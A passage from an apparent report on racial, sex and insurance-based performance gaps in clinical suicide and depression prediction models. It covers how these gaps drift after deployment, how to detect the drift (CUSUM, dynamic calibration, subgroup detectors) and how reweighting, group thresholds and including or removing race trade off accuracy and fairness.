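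*Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* tested models on a later group of patients and found that predictions about medication seemed much better for boys than for girls. However, some comparisons had very few events, and the measure, which combines PPV and sensitivity, rises with the base rate. The result is a reason to look for a gap, but the study compared the sexes at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a gap has widened.

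A model's performance can also change when a health system uses it on different people. Staff using Vanderbilt's suicide model initially had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In February 2021, Vanderbilt began applying the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. Davis and colleagues reported in 2022 that it was still only 22 in the original population. They did not break these figures down by race, but if the added patients had a different racial mix, the performance gap between racial groups could have changed as soon as the model's use expanded.

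### Changes in psychiatry that could cause drift

Several recent changes in psychiatric care, such as telehealth, could plausibly affect some groups more than others. A video or phone visit may produce different billing codes from an office visit, and staff may be less likely to give the patient a questionnaire. If one group uses telehealth more, its records will change more. Vanderbilt's model would be particularly sensitive to this because it relies heavily on counts of codes.

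New diagnostic codes can change both the predictors and the recorded outcomes. American health systems switched to ICD-10-CM codes in October 2015. In the newer data that Walker and colleagues used, 80% of specialty visits were by patients with a recent anxiety diagnosis, up from 62% in the original data, and 16% were by patients with a personality disorder diagnosis, up from 6%. The model for suicide attempts kept its AUC, so large changes in coding don't always worsen a model's overall performance. But if clinicians changed how they diagnosed one racial group more than another, the overall AUC might not reflect it.

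New screening rules change what a questionnaire score means. The share of specialty visits with a recent answer to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts rose from about 20% to 48%. When few patients are asked, clinicians may mostly ask those they are already worried about, so having any answer on record can be a sign of risk until everyone is asked. If clinics that serve mostly Black patients adopt the rule later than others, the same item will temporarily mean different things in different groups.

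Successful outreach can also make a model look worse, as Davis and colleagues noted in 2022. Suppose 100 people in a group would attempt suicide without help, and the model flags 50 of them. If outreach prevents 20 of their attempts, the records will contain 30 attempts among flagged patients and 50 among the rest. Sensitivity will appear to have fallen from 50% to 37.5%. If outreach works better for White patients than for Black patients, the model will appear to be getting worse for White patients, even though they benefit more.

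Changing suicide rates could affect calibration even if nothing else changed. The suicide rate that Scientific American used for Black Americans is about 40% higher than the rate in Rockett's older data, though the two may have been calculated differently. If the rate rose that much and patients' records looked the same as before, a model built on the older data would predict a total number of suicides among Black patients that was only about 70% of the actual number.

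A fall in another group's rate could hide the error. Suppose a model predicts 10 suicides among Black patients and 100 among White patients, but 14 occur among Black patients and 96 among White patients. The predicted and actual totals are both 110, so the model looks perfectly calibrated across the whole population.

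## How can a health system detect a widening gap?

A health system can detect a widening gap by measuring it at launch and at regular intervals afterward, adding up the increases, and checking whether the total is too large to be chance. This works well when each group has about a hundred events a quarter. In many health systems, smaller racial groups have far fewer recorded suicide attempts than that, and suicide deaths are rarer still. For psychiatric models, health systems therefore also have to track how often each group is flagged and what staff do after a flag. Nearly all tests of monitoring methods come from outside psychiatry.

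### A monitoring plan

A review found monitoring plans for only 9% of the health AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

The first step is to measure the baseline gap. The best time to do this is during a silent run before launch, when the model scores patients but nobody sees the flags, because no one has yet acted on the predictions.

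The team then chooses a time window, such as a quarter. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that a short window may contain too few patients, while a long one may lag behind a rapid change. That project used a window of the latest 2,000 patients for a model of survival in people hospitalized with COVID-19. A suicide model needs a much longer window, because only about 13 suicide attempts would follow 2,000 mental health specialty visits.

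The main measure should be the one the original audit used, such as sensitivity. The team should track both its value in each group and the gap between groups, since the model can get worse for two groups at once without the gap changing. The team should also write down what triggers an alarm, who investigates it and by what date, and who can pause the model in the meantime.

### What a health system can see before outcomes arrive

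Some signals are available the day the model runs, while others take months or years.

| Signal, compared by group | When it is available |
|---|---|
| Missing data, questionnaire completion, number of past visits | Same day |
| Average score and share of visits flagged | Same day |
| Contact, assessment or hospitalization after a flag | Days to weeks |
| Recorded suicide attempts within 90 days | At least 90 days, plus time for other hospitals' records |
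| Suicide deaths within 90 days | When death records arrive |

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes supervised monitoring, which compares predictions with outcomes, from unsupervised monitoring, which uses only the model's outputs. Flags are far more common than the outcomes the model predicts. If a group makes 5,000 specialty visits a quarter and the model flags 5% of them, the health system has 250 flags to count, but only about 33 visits that precede a suicide attempt and one that precedes a suicide. A fall in the flag rate from 5% to 4% would probably be visible within a quarter.

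Flag rates can also reveal a sudden failure. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose alerts increased by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown.

But a change in flag rates doesn't prove that a gap has changed. A group's flag rate may fall because its members are healthier, or because clinicians have stopped recording their diagnoses. A gap can also widen without any change in the model's inputs, scores or flag rates. If the same record comes to mean a higher risk in one group, the model will miss more of that group's events, and a health system can detect this only by checking outcomes.

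Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of performance larger than a set tolerance. The tolerance is useful because a test with enough patients will detect trivial changes. Testing performance only after detecting a change in the data is riskier for small groups, where a real change can easily go undetected. Health systems monitoring psychiatric models should test performance on schedule whether or not they detect a change in the data.

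### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method for detecting small changes that persist. Each quarter, the auditor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + g_t − g_0 − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The symbols mean:

- S_t is the running sum after quarter t. It starts at 0 and can't go below 0.
- g_t is the gap measured in quarter t, such as Group A's sensitivity minus Group B's.
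- g_0 is the baseline gap.
- k is the allowance, the amount of widening the rule ignores each quarter. A common choice is half the widening the team wants to detect.
- h is the alarm level.

In this invented example, the baseline gap is 10 percentage points and the team wants to detect an increase to 20, so k is 5. The alarm level is 15.

| Quarter | Gap (g_t) | g_t − g_0 − k | Running sum (S_t) |
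|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 22 | 7 | 11 |
| 7 | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| 8 | 21 | 6 | 19 (alarm) |

The high figure in quarter 3 had no lasting effect, because the next quarter brought the sum back to zero. From quarter 5 the gap stayed near 20 points and the sum kept growing. No single quarter would have been convincing evidence of a widening gap, because the worst was only 12 points above the baseline, and with 100 events in each group, chance can easily move a quarter's gap by up to 14 points in either direction.

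The auditor should record the gap with its sign, because the absolute difference would look unchanged if a gap of 10 points in one direction became 10 points in the other. A second running sum, with the signs of g_t and g_0 reversed, detects movement in the other direction.

### False alarms and delay

A lower alarm level catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table gives approximate averages for the example above, assuming baseline sensitivities of about 60% and 50% and a baseline gap that is known exactly.

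| Events per group each quarter | Alarm level (h) | Quarters between false alarms | Quarters to detect a widening from 10 to 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 15 | 105 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 300 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 15 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 51 | 105 | 9.7 |

With 100 events per group, an alarm level of 15 is a reasonable compromise. With only 25 events per group, the same level would cause a false alarm about every two years in each comparison, and a health system that compared each of five groups to White patients would get one every few months. Raising the level to 51 would make false alarms rare, but a doubled gap would then go undetected for more than two years.

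Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on synthetic data, with three sets of simulated patients for each of 16 diseases. They tracked the gap between patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. After eight baseline windows and 12 more without change, they made the model miss more cases among patients with Medicaid or no insurance. They set the alarm level as a multiple of how much the gap had varied during the baseline windows.

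| Alarm level, in standard deviations | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected, in windows | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 |

The false alarms and missed changes were concentrated in different cohorts, so they do not reflect only the usual trade-off between the two. At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm level tuned on one cohort would therefore have failed on another. The gap varied more during the baseline windows in the cohort with most of the misses, so the rule set a higher alarm level where the change was hardest to see.

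The short baseline probably made this worse. With only eight windows, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. The allowance was also only half a percentage point, so if chance made the baseline gap look 3 points too small, the sum would rise by about 2.5 points per window with no real change in the gap. After 12 windows, it would be close to the average alarm level of 31 points. The cohort with the false alarms did have a lower and more variable baseline gap than at least one of the others.

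Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, setting the alarm level using data from the population where the model will run, and resetting it when that population changes. A psychiatric model therefore needs a long baseline and a separate alarm level for each pair of groups.

### Detectors that choose their own window

A fixed quarter is an arbitrary window, since a change may happen over a week or over three years. In their study of surgery, Davis and colleagues avoided fixed windows by combining two tools.

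The first is a dynamic calibration curve, which keeps an up-to-date estimate of how predicted risks relate to actual ones. In its simplest form, the curve is

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

where a = 0 and b = 1 mean perfect calibration. Each time an outcome arrives, the software adjusts a and b slightly to fit it better, so recent patients count most and older ones gradually lose influence. If a drifts to 0.3 while b stays at 1, the model is predicting too little risk, and a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 6.6%.

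The second tool, adaptive windowing, checks whether the errors are growing:

1. The software records how far each prediction is from the current curve.
2. It keeps these errors in a window that grows as patients arrive.
3. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their average errors.
4. If the newer average is higher by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

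The data that remain come mostly from after the change, so the health system can use them to update the model. Davis designed these methods, described in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, to work with any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that the system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data.

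In the surgery study, the detector monitored all patients together, and some gaps between groups still widened. A health system could run a separate detector for each group, though a small group's window would take a long time to fill. The detector also detects only worsening calibration. If predictions improved for White patients and stayed the same for Black patients, the gap would widen without triggering an alarm, so the team would still need a CUSUM on the gap itself.

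### Drift in groups that nobody named

Outside medicine, *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia et al., 2024) tested a way to monitor thousands of groups at once. Its software, DriftInspector, lists every combination of characteristics shared by at least 1% of the training data. For each group, it measures the change in the model's accuracy from a reference period to the current one and divides that change by its statistical uncertainty. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 in any group.

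The experiments used census records, from which a model predicted income, and photographs of celebrities. In each experiment, the data for one randomly chosen group were gradually corrupted.

| | Census records | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups monitored | 192,099 | 26,597 |
| Changes missed by DriftInspector | 15% | 2% |
| Changes missed by adaptive windowing on everyone | 45% | 24% |
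| False alarms, DriftInspector | 1.6% | 0% |

When the corrupted group made up at least a tenth of the population, every method worked nearly perfectly. Some methods had an advantage when the group was smaller, because a large change within the group then barely affects the overall average.

The results are encouraging for common outcomes, but a suicide model would need a measure other than accuracy. If 0.65% of visits precede an attempt and sensitivity falls from 50% to 25%, accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. DriftInspector can monitor sensitivity instead, but then only the visits that precede an attempt count. With 100 such visits in each period, sensitivity would have to fall from 60% to about 27% to trigger an alarm. The threshold is this strict because DriftInspector monitors so many groups, so a psychiatric team would do better to monitor a short list of groups chosen in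 advance.

### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of poor performance. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator. It distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how common the outcome is or how it is recorded, and in the relationship between inputs and outcome, any of which can make a model perform poorly.

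Investigators should first look for changes to software and records, which are quick to check. One breast cancer screening system began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed (Rotalinti et al.). In a psychiatric audit, someone may have changed the threshold, questionnaire answers may have stopped reaching the model, or a new registration form may have moved patients from one racial category to another. That reclassification could change the measured gap even if every patient's score and outcome stayed the same.

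If the records are sound, the team should next check whether outcomes are still recorded the same way for each group. It should conclude that the model itself fits one group less well only after ruling out a change in recording. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest judging a change by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. A small gap that is growing quickly may deserve a faster response than a larger one that has been stable for years.

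### When events are rare

In the seven-system study by Coley and colleagues, about 16 Black patients died by suicide in nearly nine years. Most quarters would have had no such deaths, so sensitivity for Black patients could not have been calculated in those quarters.

An auditor can avoid empty quarters by updating the CUSUM after each death. Suppose the model normally misses half of a group's suicides and the allowance is 0.1. Each missed death adds 0.4 to the sum (1 − 0.5 − 0.1), and each death the model had flagged subtracts 0.6. With an alarm level of 2, a false alarm would occur about once every 62 deaths. If the model began to miss 70% of the group's suicides, the alarm would sound after 15 deaths on average. At the rate in Coley's data, seven large health systems would together need about eight years to record that many deaths.

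No alarm rule can make up for the small number of suicide deaths. Health systems can pool their counts, as they can for a single audit, and monitor suicide attempts, which are more common, in the meantime. However, the gap for deaths could widen even if the gap for attempts stays stable.

### When outcomes are late or missing

Health systems often don't learn that a patient has died by suicide. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that local sites identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in the care of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), so the VA also uses death certificate data from the National Death Index. These data take time to arrive and analyze. McCarthy's presentation mentions a June 2025 change to the VA's suicide model but includes suicide figures only through 2022.

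Missing deaths are especially misleading if staff hear about some patients' deaths more often than others'. Suppose 30 patients in a group die by suicide and the model had flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 40%. Staff were in contact with the flagged patients, so they learn of 6 of those 12 deaths but only 4 of the other 18. They know of one death in three, as at the VA, and sensitivity appears to be 60%. If contact with flagged patients then improves in only one group, that group's sensitivity will seem to rise, which may create a false gap between groups.

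Once death certificates arrive, the auditor can compare them with local reports, separately for flagged and unflagged patients in each group, to find out whose deaths the reports missed. Until then, any figure for deaths is provisional. The auditor should also count each quarter's deaths after the same delay, to avoid mistaking late records for a change in the model. For example, the auditor should compare deaths from early 2026 with deaths from early 2025, each counted a year later. This comparison can still mislead if death investigations take longer in one group, so the auditor should recalculate the gap when the records are complete.

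### When help hides a gap

Successful outreach lowers a model's measured sensitivity, so if outreach helps one group more than another, the model can appear to have a gap that doesn't exist. Unequal help can also hide a real gap, as in this invented example.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would attempt suicide without help | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 60 | 50 |
| Attempts prevented by outreach | 20 | 0 |
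| Recorded attempts, flagged patients | 40 | 50 |
| Recorded attempts, unflagged patients | 40 | 50 |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Measured sensitivity | 50% | 50% |

The model misses more Black patients and outreach helps none of them, yet the monitor finds no gap.

The VA's experience suggests that the problem could occur in practice. McCarthy reports that patients placed in the REACH VET outreach program based on the VA's suicide model had fewer documented suicide attempts, although there was no significant effect on deaths.

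A health system can check calibration among unflagged patients, because no flag prompted extra care that could have changed their outcomes. If the model predicted 40 suicide attempts among unflagged patients in each group and 50 occurred among Black patients, the difference would show that it underestimated their risk. This check can't detect errors among flagged patients, and it fails if clinicians do less for patients because they weren't flagged.

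Randomization gives better evidence. If case managers can't call everyone near the threshold, they could choose patients by lottery, and the health system could compare suicide attempts among those called and not called in each group. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that before-and-after comparisons can't separate a model's effect from other trends. It also warns of feedback loops when a model uses clinicians' actions as inputs. For instance, a suicide model that counts recent mental health contacts might raise a patient's score because its own flag had prompted a call. If staff reach White patients more often, the loop would affect the two groups differently.

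### Monitoring care after a flag

Even if a model predicts equally well for every group, the care that follows a flag may be worse for some. The best example is *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2025), which compared patients before and after a general hospital introduced CHARTwatch in late 2020. CHARTwatch predicts death or transfer to intensive care on internal medicine wards. Such studies are uncommon. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, found that only eight, including this one, fully reported on equity.

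The model's sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighborhood, but its specificity was lower for the oldest patients. Care for homeless patients changed in a way that an audit of predictions alone would have missed. The share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. It did not change significantly for other patients.

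This may be an improvement, because the hospital had asked staff to discuss the goals of care with high-risk patients, and homeless patients may have missed such conversations before. But staff becoming quicker to limit treatment for homeless people would produce the same figures. Someone would have to read the orders and find out how staff reached them to tell which explanation is right.

Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall but didn't change significantly within any one group. The researchers had no reliable data on race and didn't know how clinicians had responded to individual alerts. Because they didn't randomize patients, they can't be sure that the model caused any of these changes.

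A psychiatric health system should record, for every flag, whether staff tried to reach the patient, whether they succeeded, and how long it took. It should also record whether the patient received an assessment or a safety plan, and whether the flag led to a police visit or an involuntary admission. An unusual rise in admissions for one group may need attention even if that group's suicide attempts are falling.

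The VA already collects some of this information. Between March 2017 and September 2021, the share of patients flagged by REACH VET whose care a clinician reevaluated rose from 46% to 99%, and the success rate of outreach attempts rose from 74% to 89%. McCarthy does not break these figures down by race. If Black patients accounted for a fifth of the attempts and White patients for the rest, an overall success rate of 89% could mean 92.5% for White patients and 75% for Black patients.

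A gap in contact rates is much easier to monitor than a gap in sensitivity. With 250 flagged visits per group each quarter and a contact rate near 90%, chance typically moves the measured contact gap by about 3 percentage points. The same number of visits is expected to yield 33 attempts, so chance typically moves the measured sensitivity gap by about 12 points. If staff began to reach 10% fewer of one group's flagged patients, the health system could probably detect the change within one quarter.

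## Which changes to a model reduce the gaps, and at what cost?

Several changes to a model can narrow a performance gap between groups, but most do so by moving flags from one group to another. The group whose cases the model used to miss gets more correct flags and more false alarms, and another group often gets fewer of both. In the main test on a suicide model, the changes cut the gap in sensitivity by roughly half or more, but the model ranked patients no more accurately within any racial group. Better outcome data and more cases could improve the ranking, but researchers have tested these changes least.

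| Remedy | What the developer does | Needs the patient's race to score or flag them? |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome labels | Corrects or replaces the recorded event that the model learns to predict | No |
| More data, or local retraining | Adds cases from the underserved group, or refits the model on the health system's own records | No |
| Reweighting | Counts some training records more heavily than others | No |
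| Fairness constraint | Penalizes differences between groups while the model is learning | No |
| Removing race | Deletes the race field and retrains | No |
| Adding race | Makes the race field a predictor | Yes |
| Separate models | Fits one model for each group | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | Matches each group's probabilities to its own observed rates | Yes |
| Thresholds by group | Flags patients above a different score in each group | Yes |

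The remedies marked "yes" all leave it unclear which model or threshold to use for patients whose race is not recorded, and suicide models already work badly for these patients.

### Better labels and more data

Changing the outcome a model predicts can change a gap without any other remedy. Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, used Medicaid records of women who had given birth, including 314,903 White and 217,899 Black women. After adjustment, White women had 2.06 times the odds of a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression, but only 1.37 times the odds of using mental health services. A model trained on diagnoses flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as White women. The ratio was 0.45 when the outcome was service use, according to Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) in a review of such remedies, *Evaluation and Mitigation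 of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Both outcomes count a woman as healthy if nobody noticed her depression, so neither measures illness.

Outside psychiatry, the algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for need became less biased when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead, according to *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*. For suicide, the label that needs correcting is the cause of death. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research in which training a model on written accounts of Black people's deaths made it significantly easier to identify suicides among them. It is not yet known whether a risk model trained on corrected causes of death would find more Black patients in time to help them.

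More varied data has produced some large gains in medical imaging. Huang and colleagues describe a program for identifying skin burns that was 83% to 88% accurate when researchers trained it on African patients and tested it on White patients, or the reverse. Training on both groups raised accuracy to 99.5%. In another study, artificial images cut a gap in the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from 12.5 percentage points to 7.5 or 0.5, depending on how the researchers generated the images. Realistic psychiatric records are harder to generate than realistic medical images.

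Retraining on local data is the most direct remedy for a model that ranks local patients badly. At the Indian Health Service facility that Haroz and colleagues studied, a model later built from the facility's own records ranked patients much better than Vanderbilt's model, though hardly better than the Mental Health Research Network's. These tests covered different sets of visits. The facility had hundreds of attempts to learn from, but a health system with very few recorded attempts among its Black patients, such as the one Josselyn and colleagues studied, can't learn much about them from its own data.

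### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes a model learn as if the outcome were equally common in every group. Each training record gets a weight:

weight = (share of all people with this outcome) / (share of this person's group with this outcome)

Suppose clinicians have recorded depression in 10% of White women and 5% of Black women, and the two groups are the same size, so the overall rate is 7.5%. A Black woman with recorded depression then counts as 7.5/5 = 1.5 people, and a White woman with recorded depression counts as 7.5/10 = 0.75. The other women get weights close to 1. Both groups have a rate of 7.5% in the weighted data, so a model trained on it is less likely to give Black women lower scores.

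Park and colleagues report that the original logistic regression in the Medicaid data had a sensitivity 19 points lower for Black women than for White women. Reweighting made sensitivity 2 points higher for Black women and raised the ratio of flag rates from 0.31 to 0.79. Removing race instead did less, leaving a 5-point gap in sensitivity and a ratio of 0.61.

They also tested a fairness constraint called Prejudice Remover. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error, and a constraint changes the target to

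prediction error + η × (dependence of the predictions on race)

where a larger η forces the model to give up more accuracy to make its predictions less dependent on race. This too reduced bias more than removing race did.

After reweighting, the model flagged Black women more often, relative to White women, than their recorded diagnoses would justify. This is an improvement if clinicians underdiagnose Black women; otherwise, the model now overestimates their risk.

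Reweighting had a less welcome effect in Los Angeles, where the original gap favored minority patients. Wong and colleagues found that it cut the difference in flag rates from 23.8 points to 2.2 and the difference in missed cases from 18.4 points to 1.8. But minority patients there screened positive for depression more often than White patients, so with nearly equal flag rates they arguably got less attention than they needed.

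Liu and colleagues tried several versions of their postpartum depression model, keeping the threshold at 30%. These are the results for 2019:

| Version | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC | Non-White flag rate ÷ White flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Race set to zero, other weights unchanged | 96% | 54% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Race removed, model retrained | 94% | 70% | 0.97 | 0.49 |
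| Reweighted using recorded depression rates | 66% | 75% | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Race removed and reweighted, assuming 1 woman in 7 has depression | 72% | 70% | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Reweighting seems to have lowered sensitivity by more than 20 points, and Liu and colleagues rejected it for that reason. But the AUC hardly changed, so the reweighted models ranked patients about as well as the original. They gave lower probabilities overall, and fewer patients reached the 30% threshold. A lower threshold would probably have recovered most of the lost sensitivity.

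Liu and colleagues chose the model retrained without race. Much of its gain in PPV may come from the retraining, since PPV rose far less when they removed race and left the other weights unchanged.

### Rebalancing a suicide model

Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022), in *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, analyzed 35 million emergency department visits in California between 2009 and 2012. Their models used the record of a single visit to predict whether the patient would die by suicide by the end of 2013. Suicides followed about 1 visit in 1,000, so the researchers had to train on samples with a much higher proportion of suicides. They drew these samples in three ways:

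- Ordinary sampling balanced suicides against other outcomes and ignored race.
- Race-balanced sampling drew 7,500 records from each of eight sets: suicides and non-suicides among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients.
- Separate sampling built one model for each racial group.

The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ordinary | 43% | 30% | 32% | 76% |
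| Sensitivity, race-balanced | 58% | 52% | 63% | 61% |
| Sensitivity, separate models | 69% | 56% | 63% | 58% |
| False positive rate, ordinary | 9% | 7% | 6% | 43% |
| False positive rate, race-balanced | 21% | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| False positive rate, separate models | 34% | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| AUC, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AUC, race-balanced | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| AUC, separate models | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

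Race-balanced training cut the largest gap in sensitivity from 47 points to 14 (averaged over ten repetitions). Sensitivity for Black patients rose by 22 points, but their false positive rate tripled. Sensitivity for White patients fell by 15 points, and their false positive rate also fell.

White patients made about three-quarters of the visits that preceded a suicide, so their loss in sensitivity outweighs the other groups' gains overall. If these rates held across all the visits, overall sensitivity would fall from about 66% to 61%, with nearly the same number of flags. The PPV for Black patients would fall from about 0.20% to 0.11%. The trade-off may be worthwhile if the response to a flag is harmless, such as a phone call after discharge, which is the kind of response Reeves and colleagues had in mind. It would be much harder to defend if flags led to involuntary evaluations.

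A lower threshold for Black patients would have worked about as well as race-balanced training. By the bell-curve formula applied earlier to Coley's results, the original model's AUC of 0.73 gives a sensitivity of about 54% at a false positive rate of 22%, compared with 52% for race-balanced training. Race-balanced training did have the advantage of requiring only one threshold for staff to use.

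Separate models look like the worst choice here, because they ranked Black patients less well than the shared model did. A group's own model learns from fewer cases, and Reeves and colleagues could not train one for Native American patients, who had only 264 visits that preceded a suicide. Separate models also did worse outside psychiatry, in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, where stratifying by race lowered the AUC for every group, and most for minorities.

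### Five remedies for depression models

The widest comparison in psychiatry is by Dang and colleagues, who applied five remedies to their models of depression in four populations. They tested removing the sensitive attribute and reweighting, and three others:

- The disparate impact remover replaces each predictor's values so that every group has the same distribution. A man at the 80th percentile of alcohol use among men would get the same value as a woman at the 80th percentile among women.
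- Calibrated equalized odds adjusts the finished model's probabilities until the share of missed cases is, on average, equal across groups.
- The researchers' own method sets thresholds by group. It finds the groups whose sensitivity is below that of the whole population in the training data, and lowers their threshold until they match. The other groups keep the standard threshold.

In the American survey, reweighting reduced the sensitivity gap between low-income and high-income people from 24.9 points to 9.3. Reweighting, the disparate impact remover and group thresholds generally narrowed gaps without lowering balanced accuracy much, while calibrated equalized odds usually lowered balanced accuracy. In the smallest dataset, every method used to reduce the sex gap made the model significantly less accurate.

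Dang and colleagues then gave each remedy a single score for accuracy and fairness, with more weight on accuracy. They did this for 32 combinations of model, dataset and attribute. Group thresholds scored highest in 18 combinations, reweighting in 12, and the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalized odds in one each. Removing the attribute never scored highest, because other predictors carry some of the same information. The researchers designed both the group-threshold method and the scoring rule, so an independent comparison would be useful.

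### Clinical notes about young patients

A patient's group can affect written notes in many ways, so notes need different treatment. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) examines models that detect anxiety in young people's clinical notes. Notes about boys and girls differed partly because the patients had different symptoms and went to different clinics. Those differences aren't easy to control, so the researchers edited the training text instead. One technique deletes the sentences with the least relevant words, so that notes about both sexes have a similar density of useful information. Another alters gendered words. The researchers retrained the models on the edited notes and tested them on unedited ones, which is the right test if clinics keep writing notes as before.

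*Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* warns that some techniques for removing bias from language models only hide biases that persist in the data. For example, if clinicians record girls' symptoms less fully than boys', changing "she" to "they" will not restore the missing details. After such an edit, an auditor should therefore compare missed cases between the sexes and not rely on whether the text still reveals the patient's sex.

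### Should race be a predictor?

Suppose patients with the same record have a 2% risk if they belong to a small racial group and a 1% risk if they belong to a large one. A model that ignores race will predict slightly more than 1% for all of them, and patients in the small group will miss help that would benefit them. This is the main argument for including race, and the evidence for it comes from outside psychiatry. The clearest example is the diabetes model that caused many Asian patients to miss worthwhile screening when it left out race and ethnicity.

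The study of colorectal cancer recurrence also supports including race, but less convincingly. The overall AUC stayed at 0.75, and the differences between groups shrank partly because the AUC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

The main argument against including race is that the model learns how the health system has treated each group and then recommends continuing that pattern. Coley told The Hospitalist that models may perpetuate disparities "by presuming that past healthcare patterns accurately reflect actual needs." A study of emergency care outside psychiatry shows how this could happen. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on records from a Boston hospital that differed only in whether they used race. Accuracy was 76.8% either way. But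 adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. Clinicians decide who is admitted, so the model may have learned that they admit Black and Hispanic patients less readily. It may also have picked up real differences in illness that the other predictors missed, and the two explanations can't be separated with these data.

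A second objection is that race is a social category, and using it in a model can encourage clinicians to treat it as biological. The health system that reviewed the postpartum depression model had a similar concern. Its software was going to show clinicians the main reasons for each prediction, and the reviewers doubted that clinicians would know how to act on "race" as a reason.

Developers can sometimes replace race with more informative variables. The urinary infection calculator that Anderson and colleagues studied, again outside psychiatry, originally counted being Black as a sign of lower risk. Its developers first kept race but added an alert for cases in which race had changed the recommendation. In 2022 they replaced race with two clinical facts, a history of urinary infection and the duration of the fever. Sensitivity stayed near 95% and specificity near 35%, but the recommendations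 changed for many children. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a urine test by catheter and 7 no longer did, while among 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

Supporters and opponents of including race in a model make different assumptions about how accurately outcomes are recorded. Including race can improve calibration only to the recorded outcomes. If the records are accurate, leaving race out can harm a minority group. If officials miss suicides more often among Black people, part of the weight a suicide model gives to race reflects those errors, and including race lowers Black patients' scores because of them. The case for including race is therefore weaker in psychiatry than in diabetes, where a blood test settles the diagnosis. The Department of Veterans Affairs has removed race from REACH VET, its suicide prediction program.

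Removing race from a model does not guarantee fairness. Developers can fit the model with and without race and compare calibration in each group, using independently checked outcomes. If race still makes a difference, they can look for the factors it stands in for, such as insurance, housing or missed appointments, and try to measure those directly.

### Recalibration and thresholds by group

Recalibrating by group means fitting a separate calibration curve for each group and correcting its scores to match. If a group's true odds are 1.5 times what the model predicts, the correction multiplies its predicted odds by 1.5, and a 3% threshold then flags people whom the model had scored at about 2%. In effect, recalibration changes the group's threshold by an amount that depends on the recorded outcomes. It narrows a sensitivity gap only if the model was underestimating risk in the group it missed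 more often.

This may be why recalibration by group was unreliable in the synthetic tests by Roy and colleagues. It made the probabilities more accurate but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48, by an average of 28.5 points. However, the researchers knew every true outcome in their synthetic data, which gives group thresholds an advantage they would lack in a real clinic.

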